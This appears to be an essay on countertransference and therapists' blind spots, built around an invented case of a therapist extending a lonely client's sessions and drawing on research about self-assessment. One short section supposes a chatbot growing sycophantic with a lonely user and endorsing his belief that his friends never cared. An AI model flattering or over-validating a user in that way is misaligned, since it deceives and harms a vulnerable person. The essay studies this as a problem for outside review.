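# Countertransference and Practitioner Blind Spots as a Reason for Outside Supervision

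## Countertransference, supervision and sycophancy: the basic ideas

Countertransference is a psychotherapist's emotional reaction to a client. The idea dates from the first years of psychoanalysis, the talking treatment founded by Sigmund Freud, and therapists of many other schools now use it too. They disagree about how much the term covers, but they disagree less about the danger that a therapist's feelings can distort her judgment of a client without her noticing. That danger is one of the oldest reasons for supervision, in which another professional who is not treating the client regularly reviews a practitioner's cases.

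An invented case helps to distinguish the ideas. Ruth, a therapist in private practice, sees Martin, a retired surveyor who lost his wife two years ago and has few friends. Her sessions last fifty minutes. Martin is easy to like. He thanks her when he arrives and leaves, and he tells her that nobody else listens to him. He also tends to bring up the most painful subject five minutes before the end. In the second month Ruth lets a session run ten minutes over. By the fifth month Martin regularly gets an hour and a quarter at no extra charge, and Ruth has moved him to the last appointment of the day so that nobody has to wait. She believes this is good care because he is lonely and the time comforts him, and she may be right. But she never made a deliberate decision to extend his sessions, she has not asked what the extra time is for, and she does the same for no other client.

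Martin's mother ran a shop and had little time for him. He learned as a boy that her attention lasted only as long as he was charming and grateful, and he now expects the same of Ruth. This is transference, when a client directs feelings and expectations from earlier relationships at the practitioner. In 1895 Freud described it as a "false connection", in which the patient attaches to the doctor a feeling that belongs to someone else (Zambelli, Tafuri and colleagues, 2013, *Sobre o conceito de contratransferência em Freud, Ferenczi e Heimann*).

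Ruth's own father spent his last years alone, and she visited him less than she meant to. With Martin she feels needed, and she dreads ending the hour. She has not connected these facts. Every fortnight she discusses her cases with her supervisor, an older colleague who has never met Martin. She has mentioned Martin twice, as a client who is doing well, but not that his sessions run long, because she sees nothing there to report. The long sessions are a blind spot, something that affects a practitioner's judgment without her noticing, though another observer could notice it.

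### What counts as countertransference

Otto Kernberg's chapter *Countertransference*, in his book on borderline conditions, sets out the two definitions that divided psychoanalysts. (Psychoanalysts write "analyst" and "patient" where other therapists write "therapist" and "client".) On the "classical" definition, countertransference is the analyst's unconscious reaction to the patient's transference, and it comes mainly from the analyst's own neurotic conflicts. In Ruth's case, it would include the guilt about her father that Martin's clinging stirs up and that makes her let the session run over. It would not include her ordinary liking for Martin or her tiredness at seven in the evening. Countertransference in this sense is a fault in the therapist, who has a duty to find and overcome it. Freud took a similar view in his papers of 1910 and 1912, and earlier in a 1909 letter to his pupil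 Carl Jung, who had become romantically involved with a patient. He told Jung that countertransference was a permanent problem.

Kernberg leans towards the other definition, which he calls "totalistic". It covers the analyst's whole emotional reaction to the patient, conscious and unconscious, whether the source is the patient's transference, the patient's real circumstances, or the analyst's own needs, neurotic or practical. Under this definition, everything Ruth feels about Martin counts as countertransference: the guilt, the fondness, the pleasure of being thanked, the irritation when she misses her train. Kernberg has a clinical reason for defining the term so broadly. He observes that the therapist's difficulty is often less in discovering a hidden feeling than in handling a strong one she already knows about. Ruth knows she is fond of Martin, but she has not considered how her fondness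 affects the treatment.

Supporters of the classical view reply that a term covering every feeling a therapist has doesn't identify anything in particular, and that it draws attention to the therapist's personality and away from the neutral position she should hold. Their opponents answer that the narrow definition makes countertransference sound shameful, so analysts become afraid to look at their own feelings and miss what they could learn from them. Each side has some historical support. *Countertransference*, a textbook chapter by the German analysts Thomä and Kächele (1987), describes decades in which analysts avoided their own feelings almost phobically. The wide concept then grew to mean the analyst's entire mental life, at which point an American colleague, McLaughlin, proposed dropping the term. Both definitions have a practical drawback for a therapist in Ruth's position, since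 the wide one gives her no way to decide which of her feelings to distrust, and the narrow one requires sorting them by origin before she has examined them.

A third approach, called complementary or relational, starts from the client. Its supporters hold that a client's habitual way of dealing with people draws predictable responses from them, including from the therapist. *Countertransference Behavior and Alliance Quality*, a University of Massachusetts thesis, uses the usual terms, in which the client makes interpersonal "pulls" or "bids" and the therapist's response to them is the countertransference. Martin's gratitude and his habit of saving the worst for last are both pulls. Most therapists would find it hard to end the session at that moment. Ruth's running late with him reflects something about Martin if her colleagues would do the same, and more about Ruth if only she would.

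As a rule of thumb, Kernberg argues that the more severely disturbed the patient, the more alike the reactions of different well-adjusted therapists will be, and the less each therapist's own past will matter. The reverse holds for milder troubles. This is a clinician's generalisation, which he presents as a hypothetical comparison and does not test. Taken at face value, it suggests that Ruth's reaction to Martin is more likely to reflect her own past, since he is sad and lonely but far from the severe end of the range.

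Few writers now attribute the therapist's reaction entirely to the patient or entirely to the therapist. The analyst Joseph Sandler proposed in 1976 that a patient casts himself in one role and the analyst in a matching one. Barreto and Matos (2024), in *Navigating the Countertransference Experience*, treat the therapist's reaction as a compromise between the role the patient presses on the therapist and the therapist's own inclinations. Martin casts Ruth as the one person who listens, and her history with her father makes her unusually ready to take that role. *Clinicians' Emotional Reactions toward Patients with Depressive Symptoms in Mood Disorders*, a review of empirical research, describes this change in outlook as a move from a one-person to a two-person view of therapy.

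The American psychologists Gelso and Hayes tried to combine these positions in *Countertransference and the Therapist's Inner Experience* (2007). Their integrative definition describes countertransference as a therapist's internal or external response, prompted by real events in the treatment and rooted in the therapist's own unresolved conflicts and vulnerabilities. Internal responses are feelings or thoughts, and external ones are actions. The definition fits Ruth closely. The event is Martin's disclosure in the last five minutes, her vulnerability concerns her father's lonely old age, and her response is both her reluctance to stop and the twenty-five minutes she adds. If a colleague felt the same pull from Martin but had no related vulnerability, her reaction would not be countertransference in this sense.

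Gelso and Hayes thus keep the classical view that countertransference stems from the therapist's conflicts, but they also include conscious feelings and visible behaviour. This gives researchers something they can observe, and the meta-analyses in *Managing Countertransference* (2019) find a modest link between countertransference reactions and poorer results for clients. *Therapists' Experiences with Countertransference*, a University of Ottawa thesis, cites earlier work by Friedman and Gelso for the point that even reactions therapists regard as positive shift the focus of the work. Ruth's warmth towards Martin is the kind of reaction a therapist would be least likely to suspect.

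Barreto and Matos instead divide the therapist's experience into four components, according to whether the therapist or the patient mainly induces it and whether inner conflict drives it. The components are the therapist's own conflicts, the patient's pull, the "therapeutic attitude" (the working stance a therapist brings from her training), and whatever is new in this particular relationship. One of their examples of a therapeutic attitude gone wrong is a therapist who changes the length of sessions for reasons unrelated to the patient's needs. So Ruth's overrunning has at least three plausible sources: her father, Martin's manner, and a professional habit that has become lax. Barreto and Matos hold that all the components are always present and that overrating one does as much harm as overlooking it, because a therapist becomes self-absorbed if she traces everything to her own past and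 ends up blaming the patient if she traces everything to him.

### The reaction as a source of information

The case for learning from these feelings, instead of only subduing them, developed in London in the late 1940s. Donald Winnicott read a paper to the British Psycho-Analytical Society in 1947, published it in 1949 and reprinted it in *Through paediatrics to psycho analysis* (Winnicott, 1958). In it he distinguished three kinds of reaction that had all been called countertransference. Some reactions come from identifications that the analyst has repressed, and these call for more analysis of the analyst. Others belong to the analyst's personal development and give his work its individual character. He called the third kind the "truly objective" countertransference, meaning love and hate in response to the patient's actual personality and behaviour. Winnicott was writing about psychotic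 patients, and he thought no doctor could treat them without some hatred and fear. He argued that the better the doctor knows this, the less those feelings will determine what he does. Caldwell and Joyce note that the paper caused little debate at the time.

*On Counter-Transference* (Paula Heimann, 1950), published a year later, did change opinion. Heimann wrote that in seminars and supervision she kept meeting trainees who felt afraid and guilty when they noticed feelings towards their patients, and who therefore tried to feel nothing. She told them that they were throwing away evidence. In a sentence that Thomä and Kächele quote, she called the analyst's emotional response "one of the most important tools for his work", and she saw it as an instrument of research into the patient's unconscious. In her account, both analyst and patient have feelings, but the analyst differs in the degree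 of his feelings and the use he makes of them. Her teacher, Melanie Klein, urged her not to present the paper.

In Heimann's procedure, the analyst lets the feeling arise and notices it, without acting on it to relieve it. He then compares it with what the patient is saying and doing to check whether he has understood. Ruth has the feeling but skips the other steps. Each time she dreads ending the hour, she relieves the dread by carrying on, so she never finds out what it was about. If she had held on to it for a moment, she might have asked why Martin's grief always comes at ten to the hour, and what he thinks would happen if he were dull or ungrateful for a week.

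Heinrich Racker, an analyst working in Argentina, distinguished two kinds of identification that help therapists specify what such a feeling might mean. In a concordant identification, as Kernberg summarises him, the analyst feels what the patient is feeling. In a complementary identification, the analyst feels what some important figure from the patient's past felt towards him. If Ruth's dread at the end of the session echoes Martin's own dread of an empty evening, her reaction is concordant. If she enjoys his thanks and gives him extra minutes in return, she is responding as his mother did, and the reaction is complementary. On the first reading, the extra time is a kindness to a man in distress. On the second, it repeats an old pattern of giving him attention in return for charm, which has probably done him harm. Later authors have extended the list. *Observations on Working Psychoanalytically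 with a Profoundly Amnesic Patient* includes an "idealizing" reaction, in which the therapist feels admired or all-powerful, and a "mirroring" one, in which she feels a need to accept and confirm the patient's self.

Heimann also made a much stronger claim, that the countertransference "is the patient's creation, it is part of the patient's personality". By 1960 she was complaining that some trainees interpreted by feeling alone, cited her paper as justification, and saw no need to check their conclusions against what had happened in the session. Thomä and Kächele think the trainees had read her correctly, because she had presented a hypothesis as a fact. They report that in 1980 she told Thomä in conversation that she was amazed ever to have made the claim. Their most damaging observation is that Heimann's countertransference and the "empathy" of Heinz Kohut, an American analyst, are closely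 related instruments but led to completely different statements about a patient's unconscious. The psychologist Morris Eagle, whose argument Lasky reports, also denied that a therapist's feelings are always a reliable guide to the patient.

These objections don't refute the more modest thesis that a therapist's reaction can carry information about the client, mixed in unknown proportions with information about the therapist. If so, the therapist needs to interpret the reaction, because suppressing it would waste the information and trusting it outright would be reckless. Ruth would have to work out how much of her dread comes from Martin and how much from her father, using the same judgment that the dread may already have distorted. A supervisor can help, but only if Ruth brings it up. Kernberg counts willingness to review a case with a colleague, rather than keep it secret, among the good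 signs of a therapist's concern for a patient. The supervisor also has to do more than tell Ruth to finish on time, which would correct her conduct without helping either of them understand why Martin, of all her clients, gets the extra twenty-five minutes.

### The question about chatbots

A chatbot is a conversational system that runs on a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce more text. It generates each reply from that training and from its context, which is the text available to the model at the time: its instructions, the conversation so far and any stored memory of the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Suppose Martin spends his evenings typing to a chatbot instead of seeing Ruth, and after some months its replies have grown warmer and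 endorse nearly everything he writes, including his belief that his old friends never cared for him. Outwardly, this looks something like what happened with Ruth, but every definition of countertransference begins with a practitioner's feelings, whereas sycophancy is defined without reference to feelings. The question is whether a chatbot's drift towards agreement and closeness with one user is still a comparable blind spot, meaning a distortion that goes uncorrected within the conversation but that a person or a second model reading from outside could catch.

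## How a practitioner's reaction changes the treatment

Ruth's fondness for Martin affects his treatment only if it changes what she does or decides. In 1995 the American psychologist Jeffrey Hayes proposed a way to trace how a therapist's reaction affects treatment. He distinguished the reaction's origin in the therapist, its trigger, its manifestations, its effects on the treatment, and the factors that help the therapist manage it. Manifestations include both inner reactions and outward behaviour, which are worth distinguishing because a therapist can have strong feelings and still end the session on time.

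Three years later Hayes, McCracken and colleagues (1998), in *Therapist Perspectives on Countertransference*, used the scheme to analyse interviews with eight psychologists whom their peers had named as expert clinicians. Each psychologist treated one woman for 12 to 20 sessions, and an interviewer watched every session and questioned the therapist immediately afterwards. The researchers counted a reaction as countertransference only if the therapist traced it to an unresolved conflict of his or her own. Even by this strict definition, they found it in 101 of 127 sessions (80%). They think the true figure was higher, since neither therapist nor interviewer could report what both had missed. They also acknowledge that their categories matched the theory Hayes already held, so the results may have supported the theory or merely confirmed what they expected to see.

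### From origin to effect

An origin is a conflict or need that the therapist has before meeting the client. All eight therapists named family matters. One was angry with his mother for refusing his help, and he felt the same anger towards a client who was slow to let him help her. Others described needs, such as the need to be important or needed. One had trouble ending his work with clients, so in the final session he pulled back and avoided exploring his client's feelings. Ruth has an origin of each kind: her father's lonely last years, her wish to feel needed, and her dread of endings.

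The trigger is the event in therapy that touches the origin. Some triggers in the interviews were plain facts, such as a client talking about a death or a session starting late, but most depended on how the therapist saw the client. When Martin brings up his wife's last week in hospital with five minutes left, Ruth sees a man about to go home to an empty house. Another therapist might just notice that he has raised the subject late, and suggest that they start there next time.

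Ruth feels guilt and dread, along with some pleasure at being the person Martin tells. In a study by Hayes and colleagues, six of the eight therapists had unresolved issues about the families they grew up in, and four of those six spoke of identifying with the client in a session that stirred up those issues. The researchers treated any pairing as a pattern if it occurred in at least one session in four of the eight cases. That is a low threshold, and they offer such patterns as hypotheses for others to test. They found countertransference in therapists' plans as well as their feelings. Two therapists, for example, decided to end treatment sooner than they had intended. A plan is harder to suspect than a feeling because it looks like clinical judgment. Ruth has a sensible reason for giving Martin the last appointment of the day, which is that nobody has to wait.

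The outward behaviour is the extra twenty-five minutes, but its effect on Martin is harder to establish. It comforts him in the short run, but over months it may teach him that the way to keep someone's attention is to hold back the worst until she is about to leave. The American psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard, in *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993), describe a related risk. When a therapist tries to supply what a patient's parents did not, the patient may take it as a promise of more, which the therapist cannot keep. They also retell Freud's anecdote about giving his collected works to a patient who had been planning to buy them. The patient at once lost the ability to use his dreams in the analysis, and Freud blamed the gift for this.

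A therapist can manage countertransference by preventing the behaviour it leads to, or by making use of that behaviour afterwards. The aids Hayes lists include the therapist's own therapy, supervision, reviewing sessions and recordings of them, and a life outside work that meets her needs. It also helps if she has insight into herself and can tolerate anxiety. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a therapist work through the sequence in reverse, starting with what she did and felt, then looking for the event that prompted it, and finally asking what it touched in her. This order suits Ruth well, because the overruns are the easiest thing for her to notice. She could ask when they began, what Martin was saying each time, and why she found it so hard to stop him.

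Two of the eight cases suggest that similar personal issues in therapists can affect treatment very differently. One therapist needed to nurture and be a good parent, and this seemed to help her stay patient with her client. Another prized independence and had lost her mother within the past year. Her client was dependent, and the client's mother was dying. Information about death had helped the therapist in her grief, so she assumed it would help the client, and she mostly taught when she might have listened. The researchers suspect that therapists can make better use of a conflict the more fully they have resolved it, but they could not test this. They had also hoped to study the effects of countertransference and how therapists manage it, but the interviews yielded no usable material on either, so evidence on both has to come from elsewhere.

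### Over-involvement and withdrawal

Most of the reactions in the interviews changed the emotional distance between therapist and client. Hayes and colleagues call a reaction that reduces the distance "approach" and one that increases it "avoidance". Approach includes ordinary empathy, so it is not a fault in itself. It becomes over-involvement when the therapist rescues the client, agrees too readily or extends contact because this meets a need of her own. The corresponding failure in avoidance is withdrawal, where the therapist changes the subject, turns cold or ends early.

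Withdrawal can be subtle. A therapist with unresolved feelings about being childless noticed that she was bored by her client's "long-winded tale about the daughter". Another disliked having anger directed at him. When his client became angry, he thanked her for sharing her emotions, which by his own account undercut them. Some evidence suggests that even mild withdrawal matters. *Clinicians' Emotional Reactions toward Patients with Depressive Symptoms in Mood Disorders* describes a trial by Dahl and colleagues, who randomly assigned 99 outpatients to a year of psychodynamic therapy with or without "transference work", meaning direct discussion of the patient's feelings about the therapist. Therapists rated their own feelings after every session. Where they felt even slightly disengaged, transference work had worse long-term effects, and the association was stronger for patients with a history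 of poorer relationships. The researchers could not randomly assign disengagement, so some patients may have been both harder to engage with and harder to help.

In other cases, the practitioner was over-involved. One of the eight psychologists thought well of her client and did not confront the client about arriving late to two sessions in a row. Another, who was about to marry, kept encouraging a client in a troubled marriage to stay with her husband, saying it would all work out. Gutheil and Gabbard describe a therapist who offered a crying client tissues in a hand-tooled leather case, then impulsively told the client to keep the case. In supervision, the therapist came to see this apparent kindness as a bribe, because she had sensed that the client was about to become angry and wanted to prevent it.

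The same feeling can draw a therapist toward a client or away from one. Sadness led one of the psychologists to "clutch" at a client and led another to steer away from a client's pain as therapy was ending. *Clinician Diagnostic Ratings and Countertransference Reactions Towards Grandiose and Vulnerable Narcissism* (2025) discusses two similar dangers with narcissistic patients. The therapist may become defensive and dismissive, or may back off and collude with the patient's denial that anything is wrong. A therapist who colludes in this way can agree with everything the patient says while still avoiding him.

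Over-involvement passes for good care partly because it consists of the same actions. A good therapist is warm and sometimes lets a session run over. Research also supports her in valuing closeness. The chapter *Psychotherapy Relationships* (2025) ranks the relationship second only to the patient's own contribution as a predictor of how therapy turns out. The client isn't likely to object either. A client whose therapist has gone cold may complain or leave, but Martin thanks Ruth at the door. Research terms can also hide the problem. Kara (2020), in *Understanding Therapists' Experiences With Countertransference*, cites a systematic review by Machado and colleagues in which countertransference was "positive" if the therapist felt close to the client and "negative" if she felt angry or overloaded. Ruth's reaction would count as positive under that definition, regardless of its effect on Martin.

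Therapists need not distrust warmth. A study of depressed patients by Falkenström and Holmqvist, which Øvstebø, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Countertransference, alliance, and outcome in the treatment of patients with personality disorder*, linked therapists' positive feelings to a better working relationship and a better outcome. Ruth should instead notice that she treats Martin differently from her other clients, that the difference has grown, and that she can't state a clinical reason for it.

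### How strongly reactions are linked to results

*Countertransference management and effective psychotherapy* (Hayes, Gelso and colleagues, 2018) reports three meta-analyses of the available research, which statistically combine the results of separate studies. Each result is a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

| Relationship | Studies | Participants | r | 95% confidence interval |
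|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countertransference reactions and therapy outcome | 14 | 973 | −.16 | −.30 to −.03 |
| Management of countertransference and reactions | 13 | 1,065 | −.27 | −.43 to −.10 |
| Management of countertransference and therapy outcome | 9 | 392 | .39 | .17 to .60 |

More countertransference went with slightly worse outcomes. Squaring the correlation of −.16 gives about .026, which means that under 3% of the variation in outcome is associated with variation in therapists' reactions. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 45 in 100 clients whose therapists reacted more than average would finish in the better half for outcome, compared with about 55 in 100 of the other clients. That difference matters across a profession, but it is too small to predict how Martin will fare.

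All three meta-analyses also found significant heterogeneity, meaning that the studies' results differed by more than chance would explain. The average of −.16 may conceal settings where reactions hardly matter and others where they matter a good deal. Differences in measurement probably explain part of this variation. Øvstebø and colleagues note that some researchers ask therapists to report their own reactions and others use outside observers. Self-report captures only what a therapist notices and is willing to admit. Ruth would score low on a questionnaire about Martin, while a colleague with a recording and a watch would score her much higher. If many therapists in a study are like Ruth, the correlation will be weaker than the real relationship.

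The .39 correlation between management and outcome seems too large to come only from reducing the therapist's reactions. If good management helped clients only in that way, the correlation should be roughly the product of the other two, −.27 times −.16, or about .04. The three averages come from different sets of studies, so this is a rough check, but a ninefold difference is too large to ignore. Therapists who manage their reactions well may also put them to good use, as Heimann advised. Or "management" may largely measure general competence, since researchers define it by qualities such as empathy and self-insight that would help any therapist with any client. Where the same person rates both the therapist's management and the client's progress, a good opinion of the therapist could also raise both scores.

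*Countertransference Behavior and Alliance Quality as a Function of Therapist Self-Insight* (Dadlani, 2010) is a study of eight trainee therapists. A clinical supervisor rated the trainees' self-insight, the supervisor and trainees each rated countertransference behaviour, and the patients rated the alliance, meaning their working relationship with the therapist. The more insightful trainees showed more countertransference behaviour, yet their patients rated the alliance higher. The study is too small to overturn a meta-analysis, but its result fits the idea that what a therapist does with a reaction matters more than how often she has one.

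None of these correlations shows which way the influence runs. Ruth's reaction may harm Martin's treatment, but a treatment that is going badly can also upset a therapist, and some clients may be both harder to help and harder to be with. The Norwegian study by Øvstebø and colleagues shows how difficult these possibilities are to separate, even with good data. It followed 365 patients at 16 outpatient clinics for personality disorders. Therapists repeatedly rated ten feeling words from 0 to 4, and patients independently rated the alliance at about six months. Where patients rated the alliance lower, therapists felt more inadequate and less confident, and these differences stayed much the same throughout treatment. Among the 31% of patients who did not complete treatment as planned, therapists' sense of inadequacy rose faster, by about 0.03 points a month, or roughly a third of a point over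 a year. The therapists' doubts may have driven patients away, but it is just as plausible that therapists felt inadequate because they could see a patient disengaging. Some of the patients who did not complete treatment had simply moved to another region.

The study also found that therapists felt more confident and more idealised when patients rated the alliance higher. This is reassuring about warmth in general, but such ratings would do little to reveal a problem in a case like Ruth's. Martin would give the alliance top ratings and Ruth would report feeling confident and appreciated, so both questionnaires would suggest that the treatment was going well.

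### A client who cannot react

One way to avoid the problem of direction is to give every therapist the same client. Gelso and colleagues (1995), in *Countertransference Reactions to Lesbian Clients*, showed 67 counsellors a videotape of an actress playing either a lesbian or a heterosexual client with sexual problems in a stable relationship. At eight points the counsellors responded to her as they might in a session. The researchers assessed the counsellors' behaviour, feelings and thinking, particularly their avoidance and how well they recalled what she had said. They also measured each counsellor's homophobia and ability to manage countertransference.

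Contrary to the main prediction, counsellors did not show more countertransference with the lesbian client overall. But among those who saw her, the more homophobic counsellors showed more avoidance. This fits Hayes's sequence, in which a trigger should have little effect on a therapist who has no matching origin. As the researchers had predicted, female counsellors also had more trouble than male counsellors recalling what the lesbian client had said, while the two groups did equally well with the heterosexual client.

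Because the client was on tape, the counsellors could not have made her more difficult, so their avoidance cannot have been a response to a treatment going wrong. This is an advantage over studies of live therapy. It does not prove that homophobia caused the avoidance, since the researchers could measure homophobia but not assign it, and counsellors who scored high on it may have differed in other ways. Management ability was unrelated to the reactions in all but a few comparisons, which does not fit well with the later average of −.27. The taped client also could not be harmed, thank the counsellor or return the next week to ask for ten more minutes. A laboratory study of this kind can therefore detect a momentary reaction, but not one that develops over repeated sessions, as Ruth's trouble with Martin did over five months.

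### Small steps and hindsight

The best-known account of how such trouble grows comes from Gutheil and Gabbard, who wrote when American courts and licensing boards were hearing many complaints of sexual misconduct by therapists. They use "boundary" for the limits of the therapist's role, including its time, place and payment. A "boundary crossing" is any departure from those limits, good or bad, and a "boundary violation" is a crossing that harms the patient. They argue that sexual misconduct usually develops gradually, with each step making the next look small. Typically, therapist and patient move to first names, then to personal conversation, then to a pat on the shoulder and later a hug. They start meeting outside the office, then go to lunch, dinner and the cinema, and finally have sex. In one of Gutheil and Gabbard's milder examples, a patient walked in while her therapist was pouring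 himself coffee, he felt it would be rude not to offer her some, and she brought doughnuts to the next session.

Ruth is nowhere near sexual misconduct, but the literature on it discusses several of her habits. She extends Martin's sessions, which Psychiatric Times gives as an example of the subtle breaks that come before most of the worst violations. She also charges nothing for the extra time and has never raised the matter with him. Gutheil and Gabbard do not object to a therapist who decides to see a patient free and discusses it with him, but they distinguish this from simply letting the billing lapse. Some lawyers had also come to treat the last appointment of the day as evidence of an affair, although people with jobs have always wanted that slot. Gutheil and Gabbard regard this inference as a prejudice.

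The psychiatrist Jerome Kroll objected that this argument reasons backwards from known misconduct. In *Boundary Violations* (Kroll, 2001), he accepts that a gradual loosening of boundaries comes before most sexual misconduct, but points out that nobody had counted the therapists who make the same small exceptions and never exploit anyone. Without that count, hindsight can make small exceptions look more dangerous than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 therapists in 1,000 eventually exploit a client, that all 10 began by letting sessions run over, and that 400 of the other 990 also let sessions run over but go no further. An investigator looking back at the misconduct would find overruns in every case, yet only 10 of the 410 therapists whose sessions ran over, or about 2.4%, would have exploited a client.

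Kroll shows that a long session does not prove that a therapist is exploiting a patient. Long sessions are still informative, because in the same example the therapists who always finished on time exploited nobody. A supervisor who learned of the overruns would have good reason to ask about them, but no grounds for an accusation. Kroll wants therapists to judge a boundary crossing by whether it is poor technique or harms the patient, not by its resemblance to the early stages of a seduction. Ruth's long sessions look no better by that standard. Even if they never lead to anything else, she needs a reason for them that has to do with Martin's grief.

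Kroll also warns that fear of the slippery slope can itself do damage. He retells a case from the analyst Ralph Greenson, in which a trainee was so determined to stay neutral that he could not respond to a patient's distress about her seriously ill baby. When he still did not ask about the child at the next session, she told him that he was sicker than she was, and left. Kroll also cites a study of trauma patients by Dalenberg, who found that unexplained rejections distressed patients much more than limited self-disclosure or an agreed, non-sexual touch. He acknowledges that her evidence came from the patients' own reports.

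The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Gutheil and Gabbard had said from the start that many crossings are harmless and some are helpful. In *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings* (Gutheil and Gabbard, 1998), they complained that regulators and frightened clinicians had turned flexible standards into lists of forbidden acts. In their view, much depends on whether therapist and patient can talk about what happened. In one of their cases, a therapist distracted by her mother's illness blurted out to a patient that she was going to visit her mother. She saw at once that she might have burdened him with her own troubles, and on reflection she recognised that she had been looking for his forgiveness after a poor session. When she returned a week later, she raised it with him, and he told her that his own mother had always confided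 her problems in him. The slip became useful material for the therapy because she noticed it within moments, whereas Ruth has not noticed hers in several months.

Gabbard later became less confident that teaching therapists the early signs would protect their patients. Psychiatric News (2016) reported that he considered his hopes of thirty years earlier naïve, because serious violations had continued despite the teaching, and some of the clinicians sent to him for evaluation had been well respected. Ruth, too, could probably name most of the warning signs, but it has not occurred to her that Martin's sessions might be one of them.

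## Why practitioners often miss their own reactions

A therapist can miss her reaction to a client, miss only its effect on her judgment, or notice both and find a reason why they don't matter. Ruth, for example, knows that she likes Martin and dreads the end of his hour, and she would have a reason ready if her supervisor asked about the long sessions. Each of these failures requires its own evidence, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

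### Three ways of missing a reaction

Ruth has never connected Martin with her father. If guilt about her father keeps her in the chair, she is missing the reaction itself. To establish this, an observer would need both Ruth's sincere report that she felt nothing unusual and a sign of the guilt that doesn't come from her own account, such as a change in how she speaks when Martin mentions an empty evening. Practice at recognising the feeling, for instance in her own therapy, would help her.

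Ruth knows she is fond of Martin, but she doesn't think this affects when she ends his sessions. Asking about her feelings would not expose this mistake, since she would answer truthfully. An observer would have to compare her decisions about Martin with her decisions about clients who need as much but whom she likes less. More reflection probably wouldn't help Ruth, but a list of when each of last month's sessions ended might.

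Suppose Ruth sees the list and says that she knows she is soft on Martin, but he needs it. She has noticed the feeling and its effect, and she defends both. She could be right. To judge that, her supervisor has to find out whether she had this reason before the sessions began to run over or thought of it later, whether she applies it to other lonely clients, and what result would make her drop it. Another list won't change her mind because she already has the information, so she needs somebody to argue with her.

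Allen (2020), in *Countertransference: How Are We Doing?*, describes a mixture of these failures in his own practice as a counsellor in Oregon. One client, who had chronic post-traumatic stress, filled the sessions with stories in which he was always the hero. Allen knew he was impatient and had begun to dread the sessions, but he blamed the client's insecurity and lack of engagement. He began offering half-hearted validation, which made the sessions easier for him but did little for the client's symptoms. A group of fellow therapists helped him reach another explanation: he needed to solve the client's problem to feel competent. This is one therapist's recollection, though, and his colleagues knew the client only through his description.

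Researchers can't rely on asking a therapist about reactions she has missed. Dadlani's thesis, *Countertransference Behavior and Alliance Quality*, describes an early alternative. In 1958 Cutler identified patient material that touched on the therapist's own conflicts, then used audio recordings to code how far the therapist's replies served the task of therapy or the therapist's ego. Researchers can use this design to detect a reaction even if the therapist never recognises it. But to show that she missed it, they also need her account of the session, written before she hears the recording, and must check whether it departs from the recording more on difficult subjects than on neutral ones.

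### What therapists believe about their results

Other researchers have asked more broadly how well therapists judge their own work. For *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers* (2012), Walfish, McAlister and colleagues wrote to 500 practitioners, including psychiatrists, psychologists, counsellors and social workers, and 129 in private practice replied. Respondents rated their own skill as a percentile against colleagues with similar credentials, with 50 as the average. The mean rating was about 80. A quarter put themselves at 90 or above, and nobody chose below 50. On average they thought 77% of their clients improved and fewer than 4% got worse, and nearly half said none got worse. For comparison, the researchers cite a study of about 6,000 patients in routine care, in which a third improved and 8% got worse.

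The therapists' self-ratings look inflated, since only half of a profession can be above its median. But only about a quarter of the practitioners replied, and confident ones may have been more likely to do so. Walfish and colleagues also had no data on the clients' outcomes, so they could not tell which therapists had overrated themselves. They compare the result with an older study of engineers at General Electric, who placed themselves on average at the 78th percentile. Countertransference can't explain the engineers' inflated ratings, because engineers don't treat patients, and therapists may overrate themselves for the same ordinary reasons.

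Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005), in *A Lab Test and Algorithms for Identifying Clients at Risk*, compared therapists' expectations with what happened to their clients. *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) describes the study in detail. For three weeks, twenty trainees and twenty experienced therapists said at the end of every session whether they believed the client would leave treatment worse off than at the start. They made predictions for 550 clients, and the researchers had told them to expect about 8% of clients to get worse. To decide who had got worse, the researchers compared clients' first and last scores on the Outcome Questionnaire-45, a form with 45 items about symptoms, relationships and daily life.

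| | Client got worse | Client did not get worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist predicted that the client would get worse | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Therapist did not predict it | 39 | 508 | 547 |
| Total | 40 | 510 | 550 |

At a rate of 8%, the therapists should have expected about 44 clients to get worse. They named three, and correctly identified one of the 40 who did, or 2.5%. A trainee made the one correct prediction, which may have been luck, since three names drawn at random would include at least one of the 40 about one time in five.

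Statistical rules that used the clients' questionnaire scores did far better. Lambert says they identified 36 of the 40, while the abstract of the original paper reports 100% by the end of treatment and 85% by the third session. A fair comparison also needs the number of false alarms, because a rule that flagged every client would catch all 40. Lambert, who also worked on the Walfish survey, is a partner in the company that sells the questionnaire.

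The 2.5% does not measure countertransference, because these figures include no measure of what the therapists felt. The therapists were right about 509 of the 550 clients, and predicting that nobody would get worse would have been right about 510. When a bad outcome is rare, a therapist who thinks a client has a one-in-five chance of it will still answer "no". The statistical rules also had an advantage, because the therapists could not see scores from the questionnaire that the researchers used to define getting worse. Some clients may have declined after a bereavement or a lost job that nobody could have foreseen. To show that countertransference contributed, a researcher would have to find that therapists miss decline more often in clients who provoke strong feelings in them than in other clients.

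The therapists also judged how each client was doing that day compared with the start of treatment, and rarity does not excuse their mistakes there. According to Lambert, they saw nearly 40% of clients as improved when those clients were reporting more symptoms than at the beginning.

*Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar gap in therapists' notes at a university counselling centre. The researchers examined the notes for 70 sessions at which the client's score on the same questionnaire was at least 14 points worse than at intake, a change too large to put down to measurement error. Fifteen notes (21%) recorded that the client was worse. Another six gave the score without comment, 41 did not mention progress, and two recorded an improvement. The researchers also examined 41 notes from sessions where the score had worsened by 30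 points or more since the previous session, a decline that should have been obvious. Thirteen of these (32%) recorded a decline. Therapists don't write down everything they see, so more of them may have noticed than these figures suggest, but notes should record a sharp decline.

The same researchers asked a separate group of psychologists how they know when a client has got worse. Of the 36 who gave usable answers, 17 mentioned the client's own report and only four mentioned a rating scale. Ruth also relies on Martin to tell her how he is doing, but he expects to lose her attention if he stops being charming, so he is unlikely to say that he feels worse. She could therefore miss a decline for reasons that have little to do with her father.

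### The bias blind spot

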